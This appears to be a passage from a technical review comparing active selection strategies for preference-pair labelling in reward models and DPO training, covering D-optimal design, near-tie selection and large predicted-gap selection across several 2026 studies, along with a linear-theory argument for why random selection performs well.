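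Zhao and Jun's experiment is closer to the theory because it trains only a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 2B embeddings. They used Anthropic's human labels in batches of 50 and averaged 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved little, while choosing the pairs nearest a tie started slowly and caught up. Their own rule had the best accuracy throughout. They say that D-optimal selection stalls because it ignores the labels, but their formula uses the labels through the current estimate of θ. A reward that isn't quite linear in the embedding could also cause a stall. When the heads chose among eight responses from another model, their rule's advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some confidence intervals for its gains over the baselines included zero.

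Choosing pairs only because they are near-ties can work poorly. In Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that shared one direction apart from the true weight vector. The near-tie rule used its labels on those pairs and left the other directions largely untested, so it did much worse than every other method.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing pairs with large predicted quality gaps worked better than choosing the most uncertain pairs or random ones. Its two rules for choosing such pairs matched or beat static methods of building datasets while using as little as one sixth of the labeled data. The paper estimated uncertainty with several small neural heads on a frozen network, and it tested both reward models and fine-tuned language models. The result goes against a preference for evenly matched pairs, but the pair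 that most improves a language model's writing need not be the one that best determines θ.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers used DPO to train models of up to seven billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own responses. Their active rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. Models trained on these pairs won no more often than models trained on randomly selected ones, and each cycle of active selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some collapses in benchmark accuracy. With Gemma 2B on harmlessness, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points under one judge, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. The researchers tested only this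 active rule, so the result is little evidence for or against D-optimal design.

The candidate pools may explain why large predicted gaps helped in one study and not in the other. Melikidze and colleagues drew responses from 30 language models of varying quality, whereas Oh and colleagues used only the model in training, whose responses probably differed less. Linear theory also gives a reason to expect random selection to do well. If V is the average of zzᵀ over the pool, the average of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pool is exactly d. Optimal design guarantees that this value is at most d for every pair, so it helps the pairs that random selection covers worst but may do little for a typical pair.
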